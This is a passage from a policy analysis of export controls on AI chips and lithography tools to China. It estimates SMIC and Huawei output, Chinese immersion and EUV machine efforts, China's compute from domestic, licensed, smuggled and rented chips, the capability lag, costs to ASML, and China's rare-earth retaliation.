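| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per wafer at 20% yield | 8 | 14 |
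| Chips per wafer at 60% yield | 24 | 43 |
| Chips per year at 20% yield | 1.9 million | 3.4 million |
| Chips per year at 60% yield | 5.8 million | 10.3 million |

Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including 430,000 of the 910C. Even if SMIC made all the dies and only 20% of them worked, it would need about 11,000 wafers a month, less than a fifth of its estimated capacity. Lithography therefore does not limit how many AI chips Huawei can make in 2026, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit.

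Patel and colleagues explain that SMIC gives a fairly small share of its capacity to AI chips because phone processors have smaller dies, yield better and are better business. American Affairs reports that SMIC has pushed ASML's machines beyond their intended capabilities to make Huawei's most advanced designs, often with low and inconsistent yields. SMIC could shift more wafers to AI chips if the government asked it to, and other Chinese foundries are adding capacity. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which used to concentrate on older chips, has joined the move into advanced production under pressure from central and local governments.

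Lithography would matter more if China had all the HBM it wanted. If SMIC used its entire advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month for the Ascend 950, with a yield of 20%, it would make about 10 million chips a year. Each has roughly half the performance of Nvidia's H100, so together they would equal about 5 million H100s, less than a quarter of the 23 million that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship in 2026. At a yield of 60%, a year's output would equal about 15 million. With enough memory, how far China could close the gap would depend on yield and the performance of each chip, and a lack of EUV machines lowers both.

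### Chinese immersion machines

If ASML stopped selling and servicing immersion machines in China, SMIC would need a domestic supplier, and it may soon have one. The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported in July 2026 that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started making immersion machines. Reuters identified the company as Aishengna in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, carried by The Straits Times. Two state-owned shareholders founded Aishengna in 2023 with 7 billion yuan, and it has absorbed teams from two other Chinese lithography companies, Yuliangsheng and Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE).

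The plan is to make about 5 machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT among the first customers. ASML delivered 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Hartware's *China startet Serienfertigung eigener DUV-Lithographiesysteme* (2026).

The term "mass production" overstates what is only five machines. Reuters' source said they need more testing and are far from matching ASML's. Their speed, alignment accuracy and reliability are not public. TrendForce (2026) reports that delays at Chinese suppliers slowed production this year and that some critical parts still come from Japan. Japan could therefore still obstruct the programme by restricting the supply of those parts.

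SMIC has been testing a Yuliangsheng machine since September 2025. The American Enterprise Institute says the machine was designed for 28-nanometre chips and that SMIC is trying it for 7-nanometre ones with multi-patterning. Poor alignment would do the most damage in multi-patterning, because a machine that prints good 28-nanometre chips can still align its exposures too inaccurately for a layer that needs four exposures.

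Even slow machines could be useful if they are accurate enough. Suppose 20 of them each made 600,000 passes a year, a quarter of the maximum for ASML's machines. At 116 passes per wafer, they could print about 100,000 wafers a year, enough for about 1.5 million Ascend 950s at a yield of 20%. SMIC could also use them only for the coarser layers and reserve its ASML machines for the finest.

SMEE also makes simpler lithography machines under its own name. DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026) reported in November that SMEE says that over 90% of the key components in its machines for making chips on wafers are Chinese and that these machines are moving into volume production. The figure comes from the company itself and does not show that SMEE can make immersion machines accurate enough for advanced chips.

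### A Chinese EUV machine

China has a prototype EUV machine but is not known to have made chips with it. According to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025), a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025. It fills nearly an entire factory floor because attempts to make it as compact as ASML's machines failed. In December 2025, two people with knowledge of the project said it produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

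The team obtained parts from older ASML machines and second-hand markets, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the final buyer. About 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from EUV and DUV machines. A camera films each desk, and the graduates receive a bonus when they succeed. The greatest difficulty is the optics. Researchers have struggled to get mirrors like Zeiss's. A Chinese institute managed to bring the light into the machine's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of work.

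Other Chinese groups are working on the light source alone. In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype at a Shanghai fair but did not switch it on. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* gives its claimed output as just over 15 watts, compared with 600 watts for the strongest sources ASML sells. At a fortieth of the power, each exposure would take about 40 times as long, so a machine otherwise like ASML's would process fewer than ten wafers an hour instead of 220.

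The usable power is probably even lower. ASML measures the light after a mirror has collected it, whereas Langdao seems to have measured it at the plasma. The other specifications support this, since a 1,000-watt laser with an efficiency of just over 2% gives about 20 watts at the plasma. The collecting mirror catches only part of that light and absorbs some of it, so delivering 15 watts beyond the mirror would be surprisingly good.

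Cymer, now part of ASML, reached 11 watts with its EUV light source during wafer exposure in 2012. Tom's Hardware estimates that it took about six more years to reach 125–150 watts. Langdao's source can reportedly run continuously for over 100 hours, which would be impressive, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this. The source is already useful for testing photoresists and mirrors, even if it never goes into a production machine.

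Langdao says 90% of the source's components are Chinese. According to UDN's *陸產EUV光源樣機現身了 朗道燧岩展出高端曝光機心臟*, Langdao staff said the other 10% are mainly key parts that are difficult to import, and that Chinese versions exist but are less stable. SMEE's 90% could likewise exclude the parts that are hardest to make.

A light source, a machine that prints working chips and a machine that a factory can rely on are separate achievements, but news reports often treat progress on one as progress on all three. A machine needs precise mirrors and moving stages as well as light. A production tool also has to expose wafers quickly, day and night, with few defects. The forecasts refer to different stages:

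| Stage | China in December 2026 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Light source ready for mass production | Prototype with a claimed 15 watts | 2029–2031, according to Langdao |
| Machine that prints working chips | Prototype that makes light | 2028 is the government's goal; people close to the project say 2030 |
| Production tool | None | After 2030, according to Epoch AI; 2034–2036 in other assessments |

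DonanımHaber's *Çin'den gelişmiş çip üretimi için kritik adım* cites assessments that a commercially usable EUV machine could take 8 to 10 years even if everything goes well.

ASML's history is another guide, which AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* also uses. ASML built its first working prototype in 2001, delivered a prototype in 2010 and reached volume production in 2018. If China's prototype of early 2025 is comparable to the 2010 machine, the same pace leads to volume production in 2033. If it is closer to the 2001 machine, the date is about 2042. The Chinese machine had not printed working chips when Reuters described it, which favours the comparison with 2001. But Chinese engineers can study a working design, employ people who helped build it and buy some of its parts, while ASML had to find out whether EUV production was possible.

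Earlier announcements also justify some scepticism. In March 2025 Chinese media claimed that Huawei would begin trial production with an EUV machine that year and mass production in 2026, but no primary source confirmed this, according to Tom's Hardware. A Chinese EUV machine could plausibly make a few working chips by 2030, but one ready for commercial production is more likely in the mid-2030s. Until then, China's advanced chips will depend on immersion machines, most of which are already in the country.

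## How far have the controls limited China's computing power and its AI models?

Chinese companies use AI chips made in China, import others, some of them illegally, and rent more in foreign data centres. Together, these chips amount to about an eighth of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026 alone. Yet the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates that Chinese models are only four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

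### China's compute by source

Chips differ greatly in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's Ascend 950 equals about half an H100e, and the average chip that Nvidia ships in 2026 equals almost four.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips that China has made, bought, smuggled and rented, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. Most of this comes from Chinese companies' own chips and from renting abroad. A colleague at ChinaTalk estimated how much compute China's AI industry needs and also got about 2.8 million. The colleague admits to much more guesswork and already knew the first result, so the match adds little support for it.

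| Source | Estimate | Date | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's AI chips | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100e | Production in 2026 | Depends mostly on memory supply |
| Chips with TSMC-made dies | At most 1.45 million chips, or about 1.2 million H100e | Dies made in 2023 and 2024 | Huawei may not have used every die |
| Licensed H200 chips | Tens of thousands in mainland China, 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong | November 2026 | Based on anonymous sources |
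| Smuggled chips | 290,000 H100e or more | April 2026 | 290,000 is the low end of a wide range |
| Chips rented abroad | 670,000 to 1 million H100e | Before November 2026 | Few contracts are public |
| All sources | 2.8 million H100e | Before November 2026 | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The rows do not add up to the total. The first row is a single year's production, while most of the others have built up over several years, and Huawei's chips include those with TSMC-made dies. The table also leaves out weaker Nvidia chips that China bought legally and anything it bought before the controls.

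### Huawei's chips

The table understates the importance of the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 AI chips in 2024, most of them the older 910B, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so these chips needed 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in total, fewer than the roughly 2.9 million that TSMC had made.

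Huawei could therefore have built every AI chip it shipped in those two years without any dies from SMIC. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire (2025) says this may be roughly what happened. Patel and colleagues think SMIC was already making large numbers of dies by 2025. Either way, Huawei's output up to 2025 is poor evidence of what Chinese factories can do without foreign help. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected the TSMC dies to run out within nine months, so output in 2026 is better evidence.

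Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It gets there as follows:

1. It estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each supplier, and how many chips that memory allows. The total is 1.5 million.
2. It converts each type of chip into H100e by its processing power, which gives 880,000.
3. It does the same for Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips, which gives 23 million.
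4. It divides the two totals. The result is 3.8%, and even at the extremes of the confidence intervals it reaches only 6%.

Huawei thus makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has roughly a seventh of the computing power.

| Estimate | Huawei's chips in 2025 | Huawei's chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Under 4% |
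| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4% |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | About 2% |
| Patel and colleagues, without smuggling | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 | About 1% |

The last two percentages are calculated from the published figures. McGuire's median case has half as many chips as his high case, and the bottom row uses Epoch AI's figure for Nvidia. Patel and colleagues' estimate is the lowest because they expected every chip to need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), while Huawei now puts slower memory in about half of its chips.

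The estimates are not independent. Epoch AI takes its forecasts of Chinese HBM production from SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Patel and his co-authors work. McGuire wrote his analysis to argue against selling H200s to China, although his high case is generous to Huawei. Estimates of how many chips Huawei makes vary a lot, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department expected only 200,000 that year. But even if Huawei makes twice as many chips in 2026 as Epoch AI expects, they will provide less than 8% as much compute as Nvidia's.

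Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and others also design AI chips, so China's total output is somewhat higher than Huawei's. Epoch AI assumes that these companies get about a quarter of the HBM made by CXMT, China's main memory company.

Epoch AI's totals imply that a Huawei 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers measured only 60% of an H100's performance in practice. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips spend more time idle.

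Processing power can also understate how useful Huawei's chips are. Memory speed often matters more when a model is generating answers, and the 950DT, Huawei's version with HBM, is about level with an H100 in memory speed. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its 2026 output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in processing power but 1.4% in memory speed. Relative to Nvidia's chips, Huawei's are therefore better at serving customers than at training models.

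### Licensed chips

The United States has repeatedly changed its rules on which chips China may buy. In October 2022 it banned the sale of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020. Nvidia then designed the H800, which has slower connections between chips, for China, and DeepSeek trained its V3 model on it. A second rule in October 2023 stopped H800 sales, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has less than a sixth of the processing power of an H200.

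The Trump administration banned the H20 in 2025 and then allowed it again. According to Patel and colleagues, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was necessary to get China to resume shipments of rare earth minerals and magnets, which it had cut off in response to American controls.

The H200 came next. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the conditions that took effect in January 2026, a month after President Trump announced the change. Officials would review each application, independent US laboratories would test the chips, and China could receive at most half as many as American customers. The rule also let companies export, inside the H200, a type of HBM that they may not export to China separately.

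McGuire had calculated that 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029. Far fewer arrived, largely because China's government withheld import approval. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that about 600,000 H200s were held up in Hong Kong in November 2026. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

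An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong equal about two thirds of Huawei's output for the year. The figure of 600,000 chips comes from two unnamed people and is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Even at $20,000 each, that many chips would cost $12 billion, but Nvidia sold China only $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Either Nvidia sold most of them earlier, or some may not count as sales yet.

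On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without giving a reason. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* puts the $2.4 billion at about 2% of Nvidia's revenue, a small loss for the company. Chinese companies are also looking for permitted alternatives. CNA reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, with a combined list price above $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers those cards and Beijing lets them in, licensed imports could become a much larger source than they were in 2026.

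### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI bases its estimate of smuggling on indictments and press investigations, and runs many simulations with different assumptions about undetected cases. The low end of the estimate is 290,000 H100 equivalents.

The largest case concerns Supermicro, an American server maker. The US Justice Department indicted several employees and arrested an executive, accusing the employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips that ended up in China. No court has established that amount. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 for a recent Nvidia chip, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips.

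Other evidence points to a similar scale. The Financial Times reported that over $1 billion worth of AI chips reached China illegally between April and July 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with smuggling, although countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. It may also include some of the chips in the Financial Times figure, so adding the two amounts could count those chips twice.

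The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate by counting the chips offered on Chinese online marketplaces in December 2024. CNAS (2025) arrived at about 100,000 H100s but warned that the data were patchy and probably unreliable. Such listings can be weak evidence because a dealer can exaggerate stock and two dealers can advertise the same chips.

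Prices are better evidence that smuggling does not meet demand. CNA reports that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) in mainland China at the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. If smugglers could bring in as many chips as buyers wanted, the price would not have risen so much.

### Chips rented abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent one in Malaysia. The October 2023 rule prohibited exports to other countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the rule was not explicit about whether this included chips that stayed in a foreign data centre and did calculations for a Chinese customer. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon became some of the largest importers of AI chips.

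In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, its last attempt to control chips worldwide. The rule would have divided countries into tiers with different licensing requirements and restricted exports of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and nothing replaced it for eighteen months.

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that China rents probably around 670,000 chips, if press reports are accurate, but says the real number is unknown. ChinaTalk's simulation gives about 1 million H100e, which would be over a third of its estimate of China's total. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, had forecast that renting would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute at the end of 2027 and smuggling another 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays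 long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

The new American rule of 19 November 2026 targets this source by requiring a licence for chips going to data centres with large Chinese customers. Officials will decide on licences case by case. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless they are for American companies that meet reporting requirements. The text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

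The limit for each data centre is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 16,000, and 750 of them reach the limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, gives the same number.

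This is a low limit for a company with millions of customers, but 750 chips can still train a useful model. Running as fast as DeepSeek's chips did when training V3, they could do about 8 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than twice what V3 took. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones. A Chinese company could apparently rent a permitted amount in each of several unconnected data centres. This would let it serve more customers but would not help much with a single large training run.

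The US government also claims that the 2023 rule had already banned such rentals. Morrison Foerster calls the government's assertions about past deployments contestable, and National Law Review says the claim will surprise many companies in the region. The claim could make data centres more cautious about Chinese customers even before anyone tests it in court. The effect on China's compute will depend on enforcement and on how many licences officials grant, and it is too early to measure either.

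### What Chinese developers say about chip shortages

DeepSeek has repeatedly said that access to compute is its biggest constraint. According to McGuire, it did so most recently in the technical paper for its V3.2 model in December 2025. Supporters of the controls often cite such statements, but American developers such as Anthropic are also short of chips. A complaint like DeepSeek's shows that a company could use more chips, which would be true of almost any AI company in 2026.

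The controls seem to have delayed DeepSeek, a leading developer. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei sent engineers to help. According to Epoch AI, they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek would have had little reason to try Ascend chips if it could have bought all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

Chinese developers also have trouble serving customers. Creative Strategies' *China’s AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* reports that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, nearly reached its server limit and stopped accepting new subscriptions while it added capacity.

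The chip shortage affects training and serving differently. A training run needs thousands of chips that work together reliably, and Nvidia's chips and software are still much better for this. Serving can use weaker chips in smaller groups, but it needs a large number in total. China's government appears to divide the supply accordingly. CNA, citing The Information, reports that officials offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to prefer Chinese processors for serving.

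Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. This may be changing. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to be used for training.

The chip shortage probably limits serving more than training. A developer that is short of chips can reserve its best ones for the next model and turn customers away, as Moonshot did. If that model is good, anyone who looks only at test scores will miss the shortage. The shortage may also limit experiments. At OpenAI, final training runs made up only about a tenth of the spending on research compute in 2024. The effect on experiments is the hardest to observe, because outsiders won't know which discoveries a Chinese laboratory missed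 if it tried fewer ideas for lack of chips.

### Why a large compute gap can leave a small capability gap

The UK AI Security Institute measures the lag in time, while the compute gap is a ratio. The field is growing so fast that a large ratio corresponds to a short lag.

The compute in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. On the lower and middle estimates of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given ability also falls by a factor of 3 to 6 each year. The leaders therefore gain as much each year as if they had used 15 to 30 times the compute with unchanged methods. If a second developer has equally good methods but always uses R times less training compute, its lag in years is:

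lag = ln R / ln G

Here G is the combined yearly growth of 15 to 30.

| Leader's advantage in training compute (R) | Lag if G = 15 | Lag if G = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5 months | 4 months |
| 10 times | 10 months | 8 months |
| 25 times | 14 months | 11 months |

Chinese developers would be only about a year behind even if they trained with 25 times less compute, which is the ratio of Nvidia's output to Huawei's. A lag of four to seven months corresponds to a 2.5- to 7-fold difference in compute. These estimates are rough because they assume steady growth on both sides and treat skill at cyber tasks as a measure of general ability.

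Two countries can differ much less in training compute than in total compute, because one training run uses a small part of a country's chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 34,000 H100s for 100 days, just over 1% of the 2.8 million H100e that ChinaTalk estimates for China. A country with much less compute can still train a competitive model if one developer gets enough of the good chips, but this leaves fewer for everyone else.

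Some developers also had chips before the controls began. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that started with one graphics chip and had 100 by 2015 and 1,000 by 2019. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, High-Flyer then spent roughly $180 million building two data centres, and only four other Chinese companies had as many chips at the time. Distillation and published research also help Chinese developers.

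The test may also understate the gap. A developer can hold back its best model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and a comparison of released models would then miss part of the American lead.

Chinese developers may find it harder to keep up as training runs grow. If the largest run went from 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 25 times as much in 2027, it would need about 850,000 H100s for 100 days, or 30% of China's present total. A single Chinese developer could hardly get that many, especially if it could not use Ascend chips for training. McGuire expects China's shortage to worsen because its chip production is growing more slowly than demand for compute. But if the gains from larger runs diminish, a developer can stay close to the leaders with smaller ones, so a compute forecast alone is not enough to predict how far Chinese models will fall behind.

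### What would China have had without the controls?

Measuring what the controls achieved would require comparing China's compute and models with those it would have had without the controls. Two rough calculations suggest that the effect on compute is large.

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20–25% of its revenue in China, according to McGuire. The same share of its 2026 output would be 4.6 to 5.8 million H100e, about twice what China is estimated to have from all sources. Patel and colleagues calculated that with enough HBM, Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026. On paper, those chips would equal about 4 million H100e, compared with the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects.

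Both calculations assume that nothing else would have changed. China's government might have limited imports anyway to protect its own chipmakers, as it did with the H200s in Hong Kong. Huawei might have invested less in its own chips if its customers could have bought Nvidia's. Nvidia also sells nearly everything it can make, so more chips for China would have meant fewer for American companies. The gap between the two countries would therefore have changed more than China's total suggests.

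The controls' effect on AI models is harder to measure. Comparing the lag before and after October 2022 does not help much, because OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month and companies in both countries changed their plans. The first rule also let Nvidia keep selling the H800 for a year, so its effect would have appeared slowly.

The controls could account for nearly all or almost none of the four-to-seven-month lag that the UK AI Security Institute measured. If they cut the training compute of China's best developers to a third, then by the formula above they set those developers back by four to five months. But if the developers would have trained the same models without the controls and used the additional chips to serve more customers, the controls contributed almost nothing to the lag, although they left far fewer people in China able to use the models.

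## What do the controls cost, and does using a chokepoint wear it out?

ASML's sales to China more than tripled in the two years after the United States first restricted chipmaking tools in 2022, so the controls have cost the company less than one might expect. China has responded by limiting exports of raw materials that Western factories need and by funding replacements for Western machines. If the replacements work, withholding the Western machines will no longer constrain China.

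### What toolmakers have lost

| Year | China's share of ASML's sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 33% | €10.8 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | About 20% | €8.9 billion |

The first three rows come from ASML's annual reports and the fourth from IO+. The last row is ASML's forecast of 20%, reported in The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*, multiplied by its expected revenue of €44–45 billion. Bank of America's figure for the 2025 share, 29%, differs from the one in the table, perhaps because some figures count only machines and others include servicing.

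ASML's sales to China rose because Chinese factories bought machines while they still could, and most of what they bought needed no licence. China accounted for 49% of ASML's sales in the first quarter of 2024, and nearly all of that was for machines that make older kinds of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

According to Mint's *US-China tech war*, ASML warned in January 2024 that the new licensing rules would cut its equipment sales in China by 10–15%. Those sales then grew. Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2024 ASML expected China to provide about a fifth of its 2025 revenue. The share turned out to be a third. Sales might have grown even more without the rules, but these forecasting errors are a reason to treat the industry's loss estimates with caution.

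The ban on selling EUV machines to China probably costs ASML little at present, because the company cannot build enough of them for the customers it is allowed to serve.

A ban on selling and servicing immersion machines would hurt ASML more. The most common estimate is a loss of 14–15% of revenue and 16–17% of operating profit. IO+ credits this estimate to ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, and says it covers a servicing ban alone. AllMind AI's *What is MATCH Act and what it means for ASML?* credits it to Bank of America and says it covers a ban on both new immersion machines and servicing. The second account is more plausible, because most estimates put ASML's service revenue in China at $1 billion to $1.5 billion, only 3–4% of its 2025 sales. The bank's figure doesn't account for any machines that ASML could sell elsewhere instead.

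American toolmakers had a similar experience. Lam Research told investors in October 2022 that the new rules would cost it $2–2.5 billion in revenue the following year. China's share of its revenue then rose from 26% in the financial year ending June 2023 to 42% the year after, as Chinese factories bought tools for older chips. The lasting loss may come later, if those factories switch permanently to Chinese tools.

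### Gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has chokepoints of its own. It mines about 60% of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, lasers and many electronic parts. It does 91% of the processing, according to S&P Global's *China bans rare earth exports to 14 European companies* (2026).

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in the summer of 2023, as the Japanese and Dutch rules on chipmaking tools were taking effect. Chipmakers use gallium; germanium goes into infrared optics and fibre-optic cables. The Centre for European Reform (2024) called this a relatively mild response and took it as a sign that China did not want to escalate. In December 2024, the month the United States extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to wallstreet-online's *Kritische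 Rohstoffe*.

The measure with the widest effect arose instead from a dispute over American tariffs. In April 2025, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets made from them, whatever country the buyer was in. Applications piled up, and the EU Chamber of Commerce in Beijing said that hundreds of European companies were affected, according to Abendzeitung's *Deutsche Firmen vor Engpässen bei seltenen Erden aus China*. China announced controls on five more rare earths that October, and on some of the technology for processing them, but suspended the October rules a month later as part of a truce with the United States.

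The licences gave China bargaining power. If Lutnick was right that the United States had to allow H20 sales again to restart rare earth shipments, China's retaliation against US tariffs also loosened the controls on AI chips.

China also seems to want to protect its position. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use goods to ten American companies and organisations. Thomson Reuters' *China publishes decision adding 10 US entities to export control list* names MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, which are building a rare earth supply outside China.

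### The case of Sindlhauser

On 24 July 2026 China put 14 European companies and institutions on its export control list. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) names Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company that supplies ASML. China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM, 2026) said it was responding to the EU's latest package of sanctions against Russia, published the evening before, which had put 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong on the EU's own list. News reports have nonetheless presented Sindlhauser's listing as an attack on ASML, though most of the attention in Europe went to arms makers on China's list, such as Rheinmetall.

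Sindlhauser sells metals, ceramics and rare earths for very thin coatings. It gets almost all its rare earths from China and could go out of business within months, according to Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier*, which relays an October Bloomberg report. The prohibition also applies to foreign dealers, so the company cannot buy Chinese materials through a third country. Nobody has said publicly what it supplies to ASML, according to Xataka's *Un proveedor crítico de ASML puede quedarse sin materias primas chinas*, so outsiders cannot tell whether its closure would delay any machines.

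In October the EU and China discussed an exchange in which the EU would lift its sanctions on Yusha Group, a textile company from Hubei, and China would remove Sindlhauser from its list, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *歐盟中國制裁企業「一換一」 艾司摩爾供應商有望解除管制*. The EU removed Yusha on 26 November. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) reported the same day that China was reviewing applications from European companies, but did not name them.

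Sindlhauser is therefore poor evidence of retaliation for lithography controls, but good evidence of how vulnerable ASML's supply chain could be. Few of ASML's thousands of suppliers are as well known as Zeiss, but European officials believe that China spent a year and a half collecting information on Western supply chains and picked Sindlhauser deliberately. That period would have started around April 2025, when the rare earth licences came in. Industriemagazin's *Seltene Erden* explains that licence applicants must disclose their customers and where the material goes.

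### Do controls speed up Chinese substitutes?

ASML's main argument against wider controls is that they would push China to develop its own machines faster. Dassen said in October 2026 that limits on immersion machines "might slow down China" but would not stop it.

On the same day, chief executive Christophe Fouquet told investors that a major Chinese competitor was still unlikely. Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* reports him saying that people had been discussing the possibility for 25 years, and that a cut-off would give China "a lot more motivation" but still leave it a very long way to go. The two statements are compatible, but they support different conclusions about a ban. If he is right, a ban could limit China's chipmaking for years before substitutes arrived. A Chinese industry analyst quoted by Zhang (2026), in *ASML calls US restrictions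 on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, expects Chinese lithography to become gradually more competitive between 2028 and 2030. Zhang's newspaper, the Global Times, belongs to the Chinese state, which has an interest in making controls look futile.

Supporters of wider controls answer that China wanted independence long before anyone blocked the sale of an EUV machine. The Chinese lithography company SMEE was founded in 2002, and China set up a large state fund for its chip industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015. Supporters also argue, as Moolenaar does in defending the MATCH Act, that selling machines to China also helps it become independent.

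The second answer does not separate independence in chips from independence in tools. A factory that installs an ASML machine can make chips to replace imports, but it becomes more dependent on ASML for parts and repairs. It also has less reason to try an unproven Chinese machine, and Chinese toolmakers need such customers because they find faults by running their machines in real factories. But engineers can also learn from an imported machine by taking it apart, as the recent graduates working on China's EUV project do.

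Researchers could test the two views by comparing restricted tools with unrestricted ones before and after each rule. The main dates are 2019 for EUV, October 2022 for American tools, and September 2023 and September 2024 for the two groups of immersion machines. DUV machines that work without water are a useful comparison because the Dutch rules have never covered them.

| Evidence | If controls speed up substitution | If China would have done the same anyway |
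|---|---|---|
| Spending | Jumps after each rule, mainly for the tools it covers | Keeps growing at its earlier rate for all tools |
| Patents | Filings grow faster for restricted tools than for others | Filings grow at similar rates |
| Purchases | Factories switch first to Chinese versions of restricted tools | Factories switch wherever Chinese tools are good enough |

None of these measures is fully reliable. A secret EUV project will not publish its best ideas in patents. Factories can also replace tools that nobody has restricted yet because they fear future rules, which would make the effect of controls look smaller than it is.

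The available figures don't settle the matter. China's state chip fund raised 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The last increase was the largest, which fits ASML's view, but the fund was already large before the controls. Naura, China's largest maker of chip tools, increased its revenue by an average of 54% a year from 2019 to 2022 and 43% a year from 2022 to 2024. Its growth therefore did not speed up after the American rules of October 2022, although earlier sanctions on Huawei and SMIC may already have helped it. In lithography, Aishengna was founded in the year the Netherlands began requiring export licences for immersion machines, but it absorbed existing teams.

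Controls have probably accelerated an effort that China would have made anyway, but nobody has measured by how much. Even a good measurement would not settle whether a ban is worthwhile. Suppose China would replace ASML's immersion machines by 2038 if it could keep buying them, and by 2033 if a ban began in 2027 (all three dates are invented). The ban would restrict China's supply for six years, but governments would lose the chokepoint five years earlier. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether they would have needed the chokepoint for something more important between 2033 and 2038.

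### Why targets build around a central position

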